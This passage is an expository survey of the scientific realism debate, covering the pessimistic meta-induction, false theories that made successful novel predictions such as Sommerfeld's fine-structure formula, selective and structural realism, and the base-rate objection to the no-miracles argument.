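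Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, distinguishes a strong version of this argument from a weak one. For the strong version, suppose 100 scientific fields each have one accepted theory and have each replaced their theory three times. Then 300 of the 400 theories so far have failed, and we should expect most of the current 100 to fail too. For the weak version, suppose only 33 of the fields have ever replaced a theory, and only once each. Then 33 of 133 theories have failed, or about 25%. Fahrbach thinks even the weak version would refute realism, because nobody knows which of today's theories will fail. This doesn't seem to follow, because someone who expects a quarter of them to fail can still think that any given one is probably true, which is all that realism claims on Fahrbach's own definition.

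We cannot tell from Laudan's examples which of these situations we are in. He picked theories because they had failed, and it is unclear how to count theories. For example, he lists the optical and electromagnetic ethers separately. The induction also leaves out the evidence for each present theory. Critics make a further point about base rates: even a correct count of failures could mean only that true theories used to be rare. Kyle Stanford's "new induction" counts occasions when scientists failed to think of a rival theory, instead of counting false theories.

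In Psillos's version, the argument aims to show that realists cannot use the success of today's theories to justify believing that they are close to the truth. It starts by assuming, with the realist, that today's successful theories are close to the truth. Many past theories then were not, because they posited things that today's theories leave out. Yet those past theories were also successful, so success does not reliably go with closeness to the truth.

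If these premises hold, today's theories may still be true, but we need some other reason to believe them. The historical work is also harder than for the induction, since the critic must show both that the past theories were successful and that they conflict with present ones. Selective realists dispute the conflict, arguing that present theories retain the parts of the old ones that produced the success. The strength of the argument also depends on how many such theories there were, because with only a handful of exceptions, success would still be evidence of truth, though weaker evidence.

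Timothy Lyons turns the argument into a deduction. Lyons (2016), in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Science*, puts it roughly as follows:

1. If our successful theories are approximately true, there are no successful theories that fail to be approximately true.
2. There are such theories.
3. Therefore, it is false that our successful theories are approximately true.

Lyons reads Laudan's 1981 paper this way, though he notes that Laudan endorsed the induction in books from 1977 and 1983. The deduction is valid and needs only one counterexample, but it implies nothing about how many present theories are true.

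One objection is that history then hardly matters, since a single present-day counterexample would work equally well. Lyons replies that a longer list makes the second premise more secure. This seems right, because philosophers can dispute any single case. He also doesn't need to know which of two conflicting theories is false. General relativity and quantum field theory, the framework of particle physics, contradict each other, so at least one of them is not exactly true. Together they also imply a value for the cosmological constant, which governs how the expansion of the universe accelerates, and that value is too large by about 120 orders of magnitude.

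This deduction refutes a universal claim that few realists now defend. Moti Mizrahi, for example, takes a theory's success as a reason to believe that it is approximately true, but not as proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to saying that birds characteristically fly, although kiwis do not.

Lyons makes another deductive argument against realists who say only that successful theories are probably approximately true. He argues that we are justified in believing this only if the evidence does not favour an opposing claim, such as that successful theories are unlikely to be approximately true. Every theory on the list fits the opposing claim, but nobody can name a theory that fits the realist's claim without first assuming that the theory is approximately true.

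Counting theories this way seems unfair to the realist. Critics call the phlogiston theory false because chemists now accept the oxygen theory, so they seem to assume that at least one successful theory is roughly right. Lyons could answer that if three successive theories of light contradict one another, at most one is true, and critics need not say which. But incompatible theories can all be approximately true if they differ little enough, as Newton's and Einstein's do at low speeds. Critics therefore need cases where the theories differ greatly and their success is impressive.

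### False theories with novel predictions

Realists responded to Laudan by raising the standard of success. Musgrave wrote in 1985 that few of the theories on Laudan's list, and arguably none, had made successful novel predictions. Vickers (2016), in *Towards a realistic success-to-truth inference for scientific realism*, describes how philosophers gradually came to accept that caloric, phlogiston and the ether had made such predictions, while most of the other entries dropped out of the debate. Realists who adopt the higher standard can no longer argue from success to truth for any present theory that does not meet it.

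Lyons published a list of thirteen theories in 2002 that he considered false and that had made novel predictions. Some of them, such as Newtonian mechanics and Dalton's atomic theory, trouble few realists, who regard them as approximately true. In *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, Vickers collected twenty cases, including several from Lyons. Here are five of them:

| Theory | Prediction that came true | What scientists now reject |
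|---|---|---|
| Kepler on the sun (1610s) | The sun rotates in the same direction as the planets move, and faster than any of them goes round it | A "moving soul" in the sun |
| Meckel on embryos (1811) | Human embryos have gill slits at one stage | A vital force that steers development towards a goal |
| Lorentz on the electron (1890s) | An electron's mass varies with its speed | The ether |
| Dirac on empty space (about 1930) | The positron, a positive counterpart of the electron | An infinite sea of particles in which positrons are holes |
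| Steady-state cosmology (1950s and 1960s) | About a quarter of the matter in the universe is helium | A universe that has always looked much the same |

Another case is the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century rule for the sizes of planetary orbits. If the radius of the Earth's orbit is 10 units, the radius of each orbit from Venus outwards is 4 + 3 × 2^n, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. No planet was known at n = 3, and the rule gives 100 for Saturn, at n = 5. The next value is 196, and when William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, the radius of its orbit was about 192. The rule failed for Neptune, whose orbit has a radius of about 301 instead of the predicted 388. Because the rule was only a numerical pattern and didn't posit unobservable causes, it is weaker evidence against realism than a successful but false theory of matter or light would be.

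Some novel predictions give a theory little support because they could easily come true even if the theory were false. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer who relied on ancient myths, claimed that Jupiter had ejected Venus and that Venus had nearly collided with the Earth a few thousand years ago. He predicted that Venus would be hot, and it is. Vickers uses Bayes' theorem to show how little this success supports Velikovsky's working assumptions. Suppose our initial degree of belief in them is 20%, and the chance that Venus is hot is 80% if they are true and 45% if they are false. The success then raises our degree of belief only to 31%. But Velikovsky also predicted that Mars would be hot, which it is not. If the chance of a cool Mars is 10% on his assumptions and 90% otherwise, our degree of belief falls to about 5%.

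### Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen

The hardest case for realists may involve an extremely precise prediction. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which appear as bright lines in its spectrum. In 1913 Bohr explained the lines by supposing that the electron can have only certain orbits and gives off light when it drops from one to another. A good enough spectroscope shows that some of the lines are groups of lines very close together, a splitting called fine structure.

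The German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld derived a formula for the splitting in 1916. He allowed the orbits to be ellipses and required the electron's momentum, added up over a full cycle, to be a whole number times Planck's constant. This condition applied separately to motion around the nucleus, with whole number n_φ, and to motion towards and away from it, with whole number n_r. In Newtonian mechanics, the energy of an orbit depends only on the sum of these numbers, n, so a circle and an ellipse with the same n have the same energy and there is no splitting.

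Sommerfeld then added special relativity. An electron on an ellipse moves faster when it is near the nucleus, and its mass increases with its speed. As a result the ellipse slowly turns, and the electron's path looks like a rosette. Orbits with the same n but different shapes now differ slightly in energy:

E = m₀c² / √(1 + α²Z² / [n_r + √(n_φ² − α²Z²)]²)

Here m₀ is the electron's mass at rest, c is the speed of light, Z is the number of protons in the nucleus (1 for hydrogen), and α is a constant of about 1/137 that measures the strength of the electric force. If n = 2, the orbit can be a circle (n_φ = 2, n_r = 0) or an ellipse (n_φ = 1, n_r = 1), and the electron's binding energies in these two orbits differ by about one part in 75,000. The formula also works for helium atoms that have lost one of their two electrons, and Friedrich Paschen's measurements convinced most physicists that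 Sommerfeld was right.

In 1928 Paul Dirac derived exactly the same formula from a relativistic version of quantum mechanics, in which electrons do not follow orbits. Physicists usually attribute the fine structure to the electron's spin, a kind of built-in angular momentum that Sommerfeld's theory did not include. In *Sommerfeld's Miracle*, Vickers compares such a success to predicting the next solar eclipse perfectly from a completely false model. Physicists have called Sommerfeld's success a miracle and a cosmic joke.

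The theory had some failures. The formula gives the energies of the orbits, but to predict the lines, physicists also needed rules for which jumps between orbits occur. Vickers (2018) reports in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* that they tried six sets of rules between 1916 and 1926, and that none fitted all the data. The theory also failed for ordinary helium and for heavier elements. Vickers had argued in 2016 that these failures should lower our confidence in Sommerfeld's assumptions, but by 2018 he no longer thought this was enough to defend realism against the case. Physicists could blame the failures on the extra assumptions needed for atoms with several electrons, and most of them considered the theory of hydrogen secure.

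Sommerfeld left out both spin and the wave mechanics of the modern theory, and many physicists think these two errors happened to cancel out. Vickers tests this idea on the simpler derivation without relativity. A later approximation to quantum mechanics adds one half to the whole number in each of Sommerfeld's two conditions. With the halves included, the sum becomes n_r + n_φ + 1, which is still a whole number, and the energies come out the same as before. Leaving out the halves therefore caused no error that needed to be cancelled.

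The full formula is harder to explain. The physicist Stefan Keppeler showed that adding the halves alone spoils it and that adding spin as well restores it, so Sommerfeld's two omissions look very much like errors that cancelled. Vickers replies that Keppeler used an approximation in which spin is a separate ingredient. In Dirac's theory spin can't be separated out, because it appears automatically when the theory is made relativistic, much as the rosette appears when Sommerfeld's orbits are made relativistic. The physicist Lawrence Biedenharn had shown in 1983 that the step by which Sommerfeld removes the turning of the orbit corresponds exactly to the step in Dirac's derivation that removes the spin. Vickers concludes that Sommerfeld succeeded because the two theories share the mathematical structure that matters for the formula.

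He adds that several different sets of assumptions give the correct energies. An eclipse prediction goes wrong if the model puts the sun in slightly the wrong place, but the hydrogen energies are much less sensitive to the model's assumptions. In terms of Bayes' theorem, the probability of getting the right formula from a false theory was higher than it seemed.

This is a substantial reply. In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* (2010), Vickers had judged it "almost certainly impossible" to explain this success by the truth of Sommerfeld's assumptions. But the new explanation relies on a comparison with Dirac's theory, which did not exist in 1916. A realist at the time would have believed in the orbits, and Vickers accepts that the success should have raised confidence even in them, though less than in the mathematics. A theory can therefore make a precise novel prediction while being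 badly mistaken about unobservable things, even when its equations are on the right track.

### Whether today's theories are better placed

Realists can also accept the historical cases and argue that there is better reason to believe present theories. Mizrahi objected that Laudan had not chosen his theories at random. He collected 124 instances of "theory" from various sources and randomly selected 40. Scientists still accepted 72% of these, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. He concluded that this evidence supports optimism more than pessimism.

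Mizrahi's random sample is an improvement on Laudan's list, but it measures what share of theories scientists accept now. The dispute is about whether acceptance and success are signs of truth, and a similar sample in 1780 would have counted phlogiston among the accepted theories. Mizrahi also did not limit the sample to theories with novel predictions, and with only 40 theories the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

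Gerald Doppelt argues that our best current theories have met standards of success that earlier theories could not have met, because earlier scientists did not know about many of the phenomena involved. He thinks only the truth of these theories can explain their success. A pessimist can answer that the best theories of the past also met higher standards than their predecessors, and failed anyway. Doppelt replies that standards change more slowly than theories, so today's standards are unlikely to rise again soon. That may be so, but a new experiment can also make a theory fail by the standards it now meets. Alai adds that Doppelt still has to explain the novel predictions of past theories, and cannot do so without admitting that those theories were partly true.

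Fahrbach's argument is about the amount of science behind each theory. For the last 300 years, the number of scientific papers published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years. With steady doubling, the last n doubling periods contain a share of 1 − 1/2^n of all papers. If the number doubles every 20 years, for example, three quarters of all papers come from the last 40 years. In about 2010, Fahrbach estimated that at least 80% of all scientific work had taken place since 1950 and about 95% since 1915. Scientists abandoned all twelve theories on Laudan's list before 1915, so the list covers only about the first 5% of science.

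He then looks at the last 50 to 80 years and finds almost no changes among the most successful theories. His examples include evolution, the conservation of mass-energy, the role of bacteria and viruses in infectious disease, and the claim that the brain is a network of neurons. He infers that such theories will probably remain stable.

This sample has a weakness too, because Fahrbach does not count a theory as successful once observations have refuted it, so a list of our most successful theories can hardly include any that failed. He partly answers this by looking at the fields on Laudan's list, where earlier theories are known to have failed. In most of these fields, the present theory has been stable for decades. But he leaves out Laudan's example of the fixed continents, which geologists gave up only in the 1960s, and most cosmologists gave up the steady-state theory at about the same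 time. These may be the one or two exceptions he allows for. Many of his stable theories are also about things that scientists can now photograph or count, whereas Hesse was concerned with what the world is ultimately made of.

K. Brad Wray objects that people could have used the same argument in the past. In 1950 someone could have pointed out that most scientific work dated from after 1890, and in 1890 that most of it dated from after 1830. If output doubles every 20 years, the most recent 60 years always account for seven eighths of all science, so that figure does not make the present special.

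Wray's example of 1950 is not very convincing for physics, because anyone looking back from 1950 to 1890 would have seen relativity and quantum mechanics overturn the classical theories. His example of 1890 is better, because Newton's mechanics had then been stable for two centuries and the wave theory's ether for about seventy years, yet physicists would soon abandon both as accounts of what the world is fundamentally like.

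The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the reply that Wray treats every period as equally far from the truth. On his reasoning, general relativity would be as likely to be discarded by 2100 as Aristotle's crystalline spheres once were, even though the evidence for it is far better. The reply is fair, but it rests on the evidence for general relativity in particular, not on the growth of science.

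Florian Müller questions whether more papers mean more success. Basic results usually take less work than progress in an advanced field, so twice as many papers may bring much less than twice as much progress. Fahrbach admits that he only assumes a strong link between the number of papers and success. His reason is that more work produces more and better tests. Papers that test nothing should therefore not count. Physicists have written thousands of papers on string theory, for example, but these have not given it the record of successful tests that his argument requires.

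A fairer study would select theories by their success at some past date, regardless of how they fared later, and then track what happened to them. None of Laudan, Mizrahi and Fahrbach did this. Fahrbach does mention a similar study in medicine, John Ioannidis's 2005 review of 49 highly cited clinical studies reporting that a treatment worked. Later studies of similar or better quality contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects for another 16%. Fahrbach replies that a single study is far from being one of our best theories, so this failure rate does not carry over to theories that have passed many independent tests.

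## Believing only the parts of a theory that produced its success

When scientists replace a theory, they usually keep some of it. Selective realists hold that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that scientists needed to derive it, and that later theories have generally kept those parts. If this is right, the successful theories on Laudan's list were wrong mainly in the parts that their success did not support.

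### Working posits and idle ones

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed this defence independently in the early 1990s. For Kitcher, a working posit is an assumption used in a theory's explanations and predictions. A presuppositional posit is something that apparently has to exist for those explanations to be true, although nobody uses it to derive anything. Kitcher classed the ether as a presuppositional posit. Physicists derived their predictions from the assumption that light is a wave, and they believed in an ether because they thought every wave must travel in something.

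Kitcher made a similar distinction about words. Joseph Priestley used the phrase "dephlogisticated air" for the gas we call oxygen. The phrase referred to nothing when he meant air that has lost its phlogiston, but it referred to oxygen when he meant the gas he had breathed and found pleasantly light, and much of what he said about that gas was true. Stanford (2003) replies in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* that this gives realists no reason to trust theories, because Priestley's statements turn out true only where they did not depend on the phlogiston theory.

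Psillos called his strategy *divide et impera*, or "divide and conquer". The historian takes a discarded theory, works out which assumptions produced its successful predictions, and then checks whether later theories contain them. Assumptions that survive might still be false, so Psillos also argues that the best explanation of their survival and continued success is that they are roughly true. This is another inference to the best explanation, so it will not persuade anyone who rejected the no-miracles argument for relying on one.

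### Fresnel's theory of light

When light strikes a window, some of it bounces off and the rest goes through. In the 1820s Fresnel derived equations for how much does each. Let the incoming wave have an amplitude (height) of 1, the reflected wave an amplitude of R and the transmitted wave an amplitude of T. The incoming ray makes an angle i with a line perpendicular to the glass, and the ray inside the glass makes a smaller angle r with the same line. If the light vibrates parallel to the surface, then

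R = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

If it vibrates in the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays, then

R = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

The glass reflects a fraction R² of the light. When light hits ordinary glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees, and the glass reflects about 9% of the light that vibrates parallel to the surface and less than 1% of the other kind.

The equation for vibrations parallel to the surface follows from four assumptions and the ordinary law of refraction:

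1. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel.
2. The vibration along the surface is equally large on both sides of it, so 1 + R = T.
3. Energy is conserved, so the reflected and transmitted light together carry as much energy as the incoming light.
4. The energy that a beam carries is proportional to the square of its amplitude divided by its speed.

The energy reaching a patch of glass also depends on the angle of the beam, which brings in a factor of cos i outside the glass and cos r inside. By the law of refraction, the speeds in air and glass are in the ratio sin i to sin r. Conservation of energy then gives

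(1 − R²) cos i / sin i = T² cos r / sin r

Dividing the left side by 1 + R and the right side by T, which are equal, leaves

(1 − R) cos i / sin i = (1 + R) cos r / sin r

Solving this for R gives Fresnel's equation.

Fresnel thought the vibration was a movement of the ether. He also thought the ether was equally stiff in air and glass but denser in glass, and the fourth assumption follows from this. In James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the 1860s, light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields, and the amplitude is the strength of the electric field. All four assumptions still hold for materials that are barely magnetic, such as glass. The electric field along the surface is the same on both sides, and the energy depends on the field's strength just as Fresnel thought it depended on the ether's movement. Every step of the derivation therefore still holds, without any claim about the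 stiffness or density of an ether.

Maxwell still believed in an ether, as did most physicists until after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. But nobody needed the ether's mechanical properties to derive the equations from Maxwell's theory. The bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow does not depend on them either. The spot appears because waves passing the edge of the disc all travel the same distance to the centre of the shadow, so they arrive in step and reinforce one another.

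This is a strong case for selective realism, because the surviving assumptions are about something nobody can see. Vickers recounts that Psillos cites two of them, the conservation of energy and the link between energy and the square of the amplitude, as claims that Fresnel needed and got right. Saatsi (2005) uses the same episode to argue for belief in the properties that produced a theory's success, which quite different things could have. For example, the motion of an ether and an electric field can each match across the surface of the glass.

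The caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid, fits the same pattern. Laplace's correction to the speed of sound needed only the claims that air gets hotter when compressed quickly, which raises its pressure further, and that the heat has no time to escape. Physicists still accept both claims. Psillos argues that the success of the calculation therefore never supported the idea that heat is a fluid.

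### Tests for essential assumptions

Psillos proposed a general test. Suppose scientists derive a prediction P from a hypothesis H, some other hypotheses H′ and auxiliary assumptions A. Then H is essential to the prediction if

1. H, H′ and A together imply P,
2. H′ and A do not imply P without H, and
3. no other available hypothesis that is consistent with H′ and A could replace H in the derivation.

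A replacement counts only if scientists have independent reasons to consider it, it is not ad hoc and it could explain something.

In 2006 Timothy Lyons objected to the third condition. Whether a hypothesis helped to produce a prediction depends on the derivation scientists actually gave, not on alternatives they didn't use. The condition is also vague about when the alternative must be available and how much it must explain. Lyons concluded that realists should credit every hypothesis scientists actually used. But Kepler used the sun's "moving soul" to predict that the sun rotates, so realists would then have to believe in that soul.

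Vickers (2016), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI*, replaces the third condition, and Mario Alai has defended the change. On their version, a hypothesis earns no belief from a prediction if it did its work only because it entails a weaker claim that would have been enough. Vickers illustrates this with a crowded lift, adapting an example of Saatsi's:

1. The lift will not move if its load is over the limit.
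2. The load is 50 kg over the limit.
3. Therefore, the lift will not move.

If the load is 80 kg over the limit, the second premise is false but the prediction is still correct. The premise entails the weaker claim that the load is over the limit, and that claim gives the same prediction. A stuck lift therefore doesn't justify concluding that its load is exactly 50 kg over the limit.

Bohr's theory of the atom is a real example. In 1913 Bohr used it to predict the spectral lines of helium atoms that have lost one of their two electrons. In the theory, the remaining electron can have only the energies −54.4/n² electronvolts, where n is a positive whole number. An electron that drops from n = 4 to n = 3 loses 54.4 × (1/9 − 1/16), or about 2.64 electronvolts, which the atom emits as blue light with a wavelength of about 469 nanometres. Physicists had attributed this line to hydrogen, but experiments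 with helium supported Bohr. Einstein reportedly responded that "the theory of Bohr must then be right".

Bohr assumed that the electron circles the nucleus only in certain orbits, which entails that it can have only certain energies. Only the energies appear in the calculation of the spectral lines. In John Norton's reconstruction, orbits enter only under conditions where the theory has to agree with classical physics. The successful prediction therefore supports only the energies, which physicists still accept even though they have given up definite orbits.

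This repair is much better than crediting everything that scientists used, but it does not always give a clear answer about what to believe. Suppose a lift can carry 130 kg, and someone predicts that it will not move with Ann and Bob inside because they each weigh 80 kg. Given either person's weight, the prediction requires only that the other weighs more than 50 kg. But if both claims are weakened to "more than 50 kg", the prediction no longer follows. Vickers describes this problem in general terms and leaves it open. One could believe only that Ann and Bob together weigh more than 130 kg, but with a real theory it may be hard to say what such a combined claim means.

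It is also unclear how far to weaken a hypothesis. The weakest claim that yields a prediction is the prediction itself, and someone who believes only that is not a realist. Vickers concedes that even the claim about energies might be stronger than necessary, and that perhaps only some abstract mathematical structure deserves belief. Alai denies that the test requires weakening hypotheses that far. Dean Peters objects that the test overlooks how theories unify different facts, since it may take a stronger claim to explain why all the predictions come true than to derive each one separately.

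### Counterexamples from medicine and nuclear physics

In *Against Selective Realism(s)*, Tulodziecki (2017) argues that the zymotic theory of disease is a counterexample to even the updated versions of selective realism. According to this nineteenth-century theory, decaying matter gives off poisons that cause disease in the body by a process like fermentation. William Farr, a medical statistician who held the theory, found that London's cholera epidemic of 1848–49 killed the fewest people in districts high above the Thames, which the theory could explain if the poison collected over low, damp ground. In fact, cholera spread through dirty water, which was a greater danger in the low-lying districts.

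A realist could reply that Farr needed only the weaker claim that something harmful was more common near the river. That claim is true, but it gives almost no information about what the harmful thing was, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Florian Boge's counterexamples from psychological testing and nuclear physics. His main example is a pair of models of the atomic nucleus that physicists still use. The liquid-drop model treats the protons and neutrons as tightly bound, so that each travels only a short distance before colliding with another. It predicts how the nucleus vibrates as a whole. In the shell model, the particles move almost freely and can complete several orbits before anything disturbs them. This model predicts that nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable.

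Each model needs its own assumption about collisions to make its predictions, and the two assumptions contradict each other. Boge argues that both therefore count as working posits, although they cannot both be even approximately true. A realist can hope for a unified theory in which each assumption holds under different conditions, but Boge sees little sign of one. The example comes from only one field, and many physicists would call both models simplifications. Still, it is harder to dismiss than an example from a discarded theory, because nobody can say that scientists have since learned which assumption was not needed for the predictions.

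### Whether realists choose with hindsight

Kyle Stanford's main objection is that realists use present theories to decide which parts of past theories produced their success. When part of an old theory survives, realists regard it as true and, for the same reason, credit it with the old theory's success. It is then no surprise that the parts they credit are also the parts they regard as true. To know which parts of present theories to believe, we would need a test that scientists could have applied to an old theory before anyone replaced it.

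Stanford also argues that scientists have been poor judges of what their theories needed. Maxwell insisted in 1873 that energy passing from one body to another must exist in some material medium on the way. Antoine Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of the effects of heat without a real, material fluid. In 1892 the biologist August Weismann argued that cells could not develop differently unless they received different hereditary material. Biologists now know that almost all of a body's cells carry the same genes but differ in which ones they use.

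These cases show that scientists can be wrong about what is indispensable, but Maxwell and Lavoisier were mostly reporting what they could not imagine doing without, rather than checking which assumptions their derivations used. Vickers points out that even if Bohr could not imagine fixed energies without fixed orbits, he could still have noticed that his calculation used only the energies. Vickers therefore thinks that scientists can identify at least some unsupported assumptions in advance. He adds that a realist can answer a historical counterexample by showing that its false assumption was redundant, without saying which assumptions deserve belief. This is a fair defence against the critics, but it gives little guidance about which parts of present theories to believe.

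This guidance matters most for predictions that nobody has tested. Physicists who trusted the ether as much as they trusted the wave theory expected the Earth's motion through it to affect measurements of the speed of light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this effect and found nothing of the expected size. A theory's success supports an untested prediction only if the prediction follows from the parts of the theory that produced that success. A theory that has never made a successful prediction has no working posits in this sense, so selective realism gives no reason to believe any of it.

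Psillos replies to Stanford that a theory's success doesn't depend on whether it is later replaced, so historians can ask what produced the success of Newton's theory without consulting Einstein's. His example is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun moves forward by about 574 arcseconds per century. Using Newton's law of gravity, astronomers had attributed 531 of these to the pull of the other planets, which left 43 unexplained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein took the 531 arcseconds for granted. He therefore required general relativity to reproduce Newton's law as a limiting case, and then explained the remaining 43 by the curvature of space-time.

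The example shows that scientists can identify a source of success before they have a new theory. But many physicists before Einstein would also have credited the success to a force between the sun and the planets. In general relativity there is no such force, since planets follow the straightest possible paths through curved space-time. The mathematical law survived, as an approximation, much better than the account of what gravity is.

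### Structural realism

Structural realists conclude from such cases that we should believe what a successful theory implies about the relations between things, usually expressed in equations, but not what it implies about the nature of those things.

Pierre Duhem and Henri Poincaré defended versions of this view early in the twentieth century. Duhem divided a theory into a representative part, which organises experimental laws mathematically, and an explanatory part, which is about hidden causes. He argued that new theories keep much of the representative part of old ones and drop the explanations. He also thought a good system of laws comes to reflect real relations among things, and that successful novel predictions are a sign of this.

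Poincaré responded to the "bankruptcy of science" debate in a lecture in Paris in 1900. His main example was Fresnel's equations, which Maxwell's theory reproduces exactly. Physicists had changed their minds about what the equations described, but Poincaré held that the relations they expressed were as real as before. He thought words such as "motion" and "electric current" were only images of objects that will always be hidden from us.

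John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 to accommodate both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic meta-induction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains. On his view, Fresnel's theory succeeded because it described the structure of light correctly, even though it was wrong about the nature of light, which is why physicists could later discard its ether. But Fresnel's equations are an unusually favourable example, because old equations more often survive only as approximations, as Newton's law does.

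Stemeroff (2022) stresses that when a new theory keeps a structure from an old one, this supports realism only if the structure correctly represents the same reality in both theories. Otherwise, scientists may simply find it convenient to keep equations that work.

Stanford gives an example of an equation whose survival in later science is little evidence that it describes the world correctly. In the 1890s Francis Galton proposed that a child inherits half of its hereditary material from its parents, a quarter from its grandparents, an eighth from its great-grandparents and so on. Under certain conditions, modern genetics gives the same averages for a whole population. But a child gets its genes only from its parents, so a structural realist who had trusted Galton's fractions would have been badly misled about how inheritance works.

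Philosophers also disagree about what counts as structure. Psillos thinks that Fresnel's claim about energy and amplitude goes beyond structure, because it is about what light is like. Ioannis Votsis replies that the claim is a mathematical relation involving the amplitude of light, which he counts as observable in a broad sense because physicists can measure it. Vickers objects that almost any theoretical quantity would then be observable. Such flexible definitions make it hard to see what could count as a counterexample to structural realism.

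### Ramsey sentences and Newman's objection

The philosopher Grover Maxwell made the idea of structure precise in 1970, and Worrall later adopted a similar version. They used a method that Frank Ramsey had proposed in 1929. It replaces each theoretical term with a variable and adds "there is something such that" at the front. If a theory T has theoretical terms t₁ to tₙ and observational terms o₁ to oₘ, its Ramsey sentence is

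∃u₁ … ∃uₙ T(u₁, …, uₙ; o₁, …, oₘ)

For example, a theory of plant disease might consist of the single claim that a sample of sap infects healthy plants if and only if it contains viruses. Its Ramsey sentence is "There is some kind of thing, U, such that a sample of sap infects healthy plants if and only if it contains a U." This sentence makes the same observable predictions as the theory but does not specify what a U is. It also avoids the question of whether "virus" refers to anything, because the word no longer appears.

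The mathematician Max Newman had already found a serious problem with this approach in 1928, when he replied to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the unobservable world. The approach allows any collection of things to count as a "kind". If U is a collection of water molecules, one from each infectious sample, then every infectious sample contains a U and no other sample does, so the Ramsey sentence is true even if there are no viruses.

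A more detailed theory does not avoid the problem. If it said that every infectious sample contains at least a million viruses, the Ramsey sentence would require only that each such sample contain at least a million things of some sort. In general, if a theory is right about everything observable and there are enough things in the world, its Ramsey sentence must be true. Someone who believes only the Ramsey sentence therefore believes hardly more than a constructive empiricist does.

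A structural realist can answer that U must be a natural kind, not an arbitrary collection of molecules. This blocks the trick, but it requires a claim about which unobservable things really belong together, which goes beyond structure.

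## Judging theories one at a time

Selective realists disagree about which parts of a theory deserve belief, but most look for one rule that applies to every successful theory. Other philosophers doubt that such a rule exists. They also want to drop both general arguments in the dispute, the argument that science is true because it succeeds and the argument that we should doubt current theories because past ones failed. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, call these wholesale arguments because their conclusions cover all or most of mature science. A retail argument concerns one kind of thing, such as atoms or neutrinos, and uses the evidence that scientists would cite for it.

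### The missing base rate

Suppose that 1 theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5% of false theories succeed too. Out of 1,000 theories, all 20 true ones succeed, and so do 49 of the 980 false ones. So 20 of the 69 successful theories are true. Success therefore raises the chance that a theory is true from 0.02 to about 0.29, but a successful theory is still probably false.

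Colin Howson concluded in 2000 that the no-miracles argument commits the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging evidence for something without considering how common that thing is. The argument's premises are that true theories usually succeed and that false ones rarely do. Both premises hold in this example, yet it would be wrong to conclude that a successful theory is probably true. With these success rates, a successful theory is probably true only if more than 1 in 21 of all theories are true.

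A more demanding standard of success helps only if true theories are not too rare. If only 1 false theory in 1,000 could meet the standard, the chance that a successful theory is true would rise from 29% to 95% in the example. But if only 1 theory in 10,000 were true, that chance would be only 9% even under this standard.

Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone could find the real base rate by counting all the theories that scientists have considered, since it is unclear how many versions of Newtonian mechanics alone there have been. Counting only the theories that scientists now accept would not solve the problem, because scientists accepted them largely for their success, and so nearly all of them would be successful whether they were true or false. If a realist had independent grounds for a high base rate, the no-miracles argument would be unnecessary, as Devitt also argues.

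Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that the same problem affects the other side. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory that refers, six successful theories fail to refer. Suppose that theories that refer count as true, the rest count as false, and 1 past theory in 121 was true. At the original success rates, the one true theory in every 121 succeeds and so do 6 of the 120 false ones, which gives Laudan's ratio. A true theory is still 20 times as likely to succeed as a false one.

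A long list of successful but false theories may therefore show only that true theories used to be rare. A pessimist who draws a conclusion about today's theories has to assume that true ones are still as rare. If half of today's candidate theories were true, about 95% of the successful ones would be true.

Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, defends the pessimists by pointing to the aim of their argument, which on a common reading is to stop realists from treating success as a reliable test of truth. The example shows that a test can be quite reliable even when most of the theories that pass it are false. But this does little to help realists, because if six in seven successful past theories were false, success alone was a poor reason to believe a theory at the time. Realists need some evidence that the situation has changed.

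### Replies to the base-rate objection

Devitt argues in *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) that the objection does not apply to realists, because they defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. He is right about what careful realists claim. But a critic can still ask what share of well-established theories are true, and the answer depends partly on what share of all the theories scientists tested were true.

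Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the charge of base rate fallacy assumes theories are chosen at random. Scientists do not choose theories that way, and she takes their high rate of success as evidence that they tend to select true ones. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory*, reports critics' reply that this sets no lower limit on how probable a theory was before its success. Dyck, in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, also rejects Psillos's attempt to defend the argument with cases in which it is proper to ignore the base rate.

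A more promising reply, from Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, is to estimate the base rate from how often theories in a field succeed. Suppose scientists have tested 100 theories in a field and 30 have succeeded. If at most 5% of false theories succeed, we should expect at most 5 of the 30 to be false, and so at least 25 of the 100 to be true. A new theory from the same field that passes its tests then has at least a 25 in 30 chance of being true.

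Nyström defends this reasoning as a valid way to complete the no-miracles argument. The conclusion still depends on the 5% figure, which pessimists dispute. Florian Boge points out that the successful theories in a field may contradict one another. If they fall into ten incompatible groups, at most one group can be even approximately true. Nyström accepts that we might then have reason to think that false theories often succeed in that field.

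### Evidence for particular things

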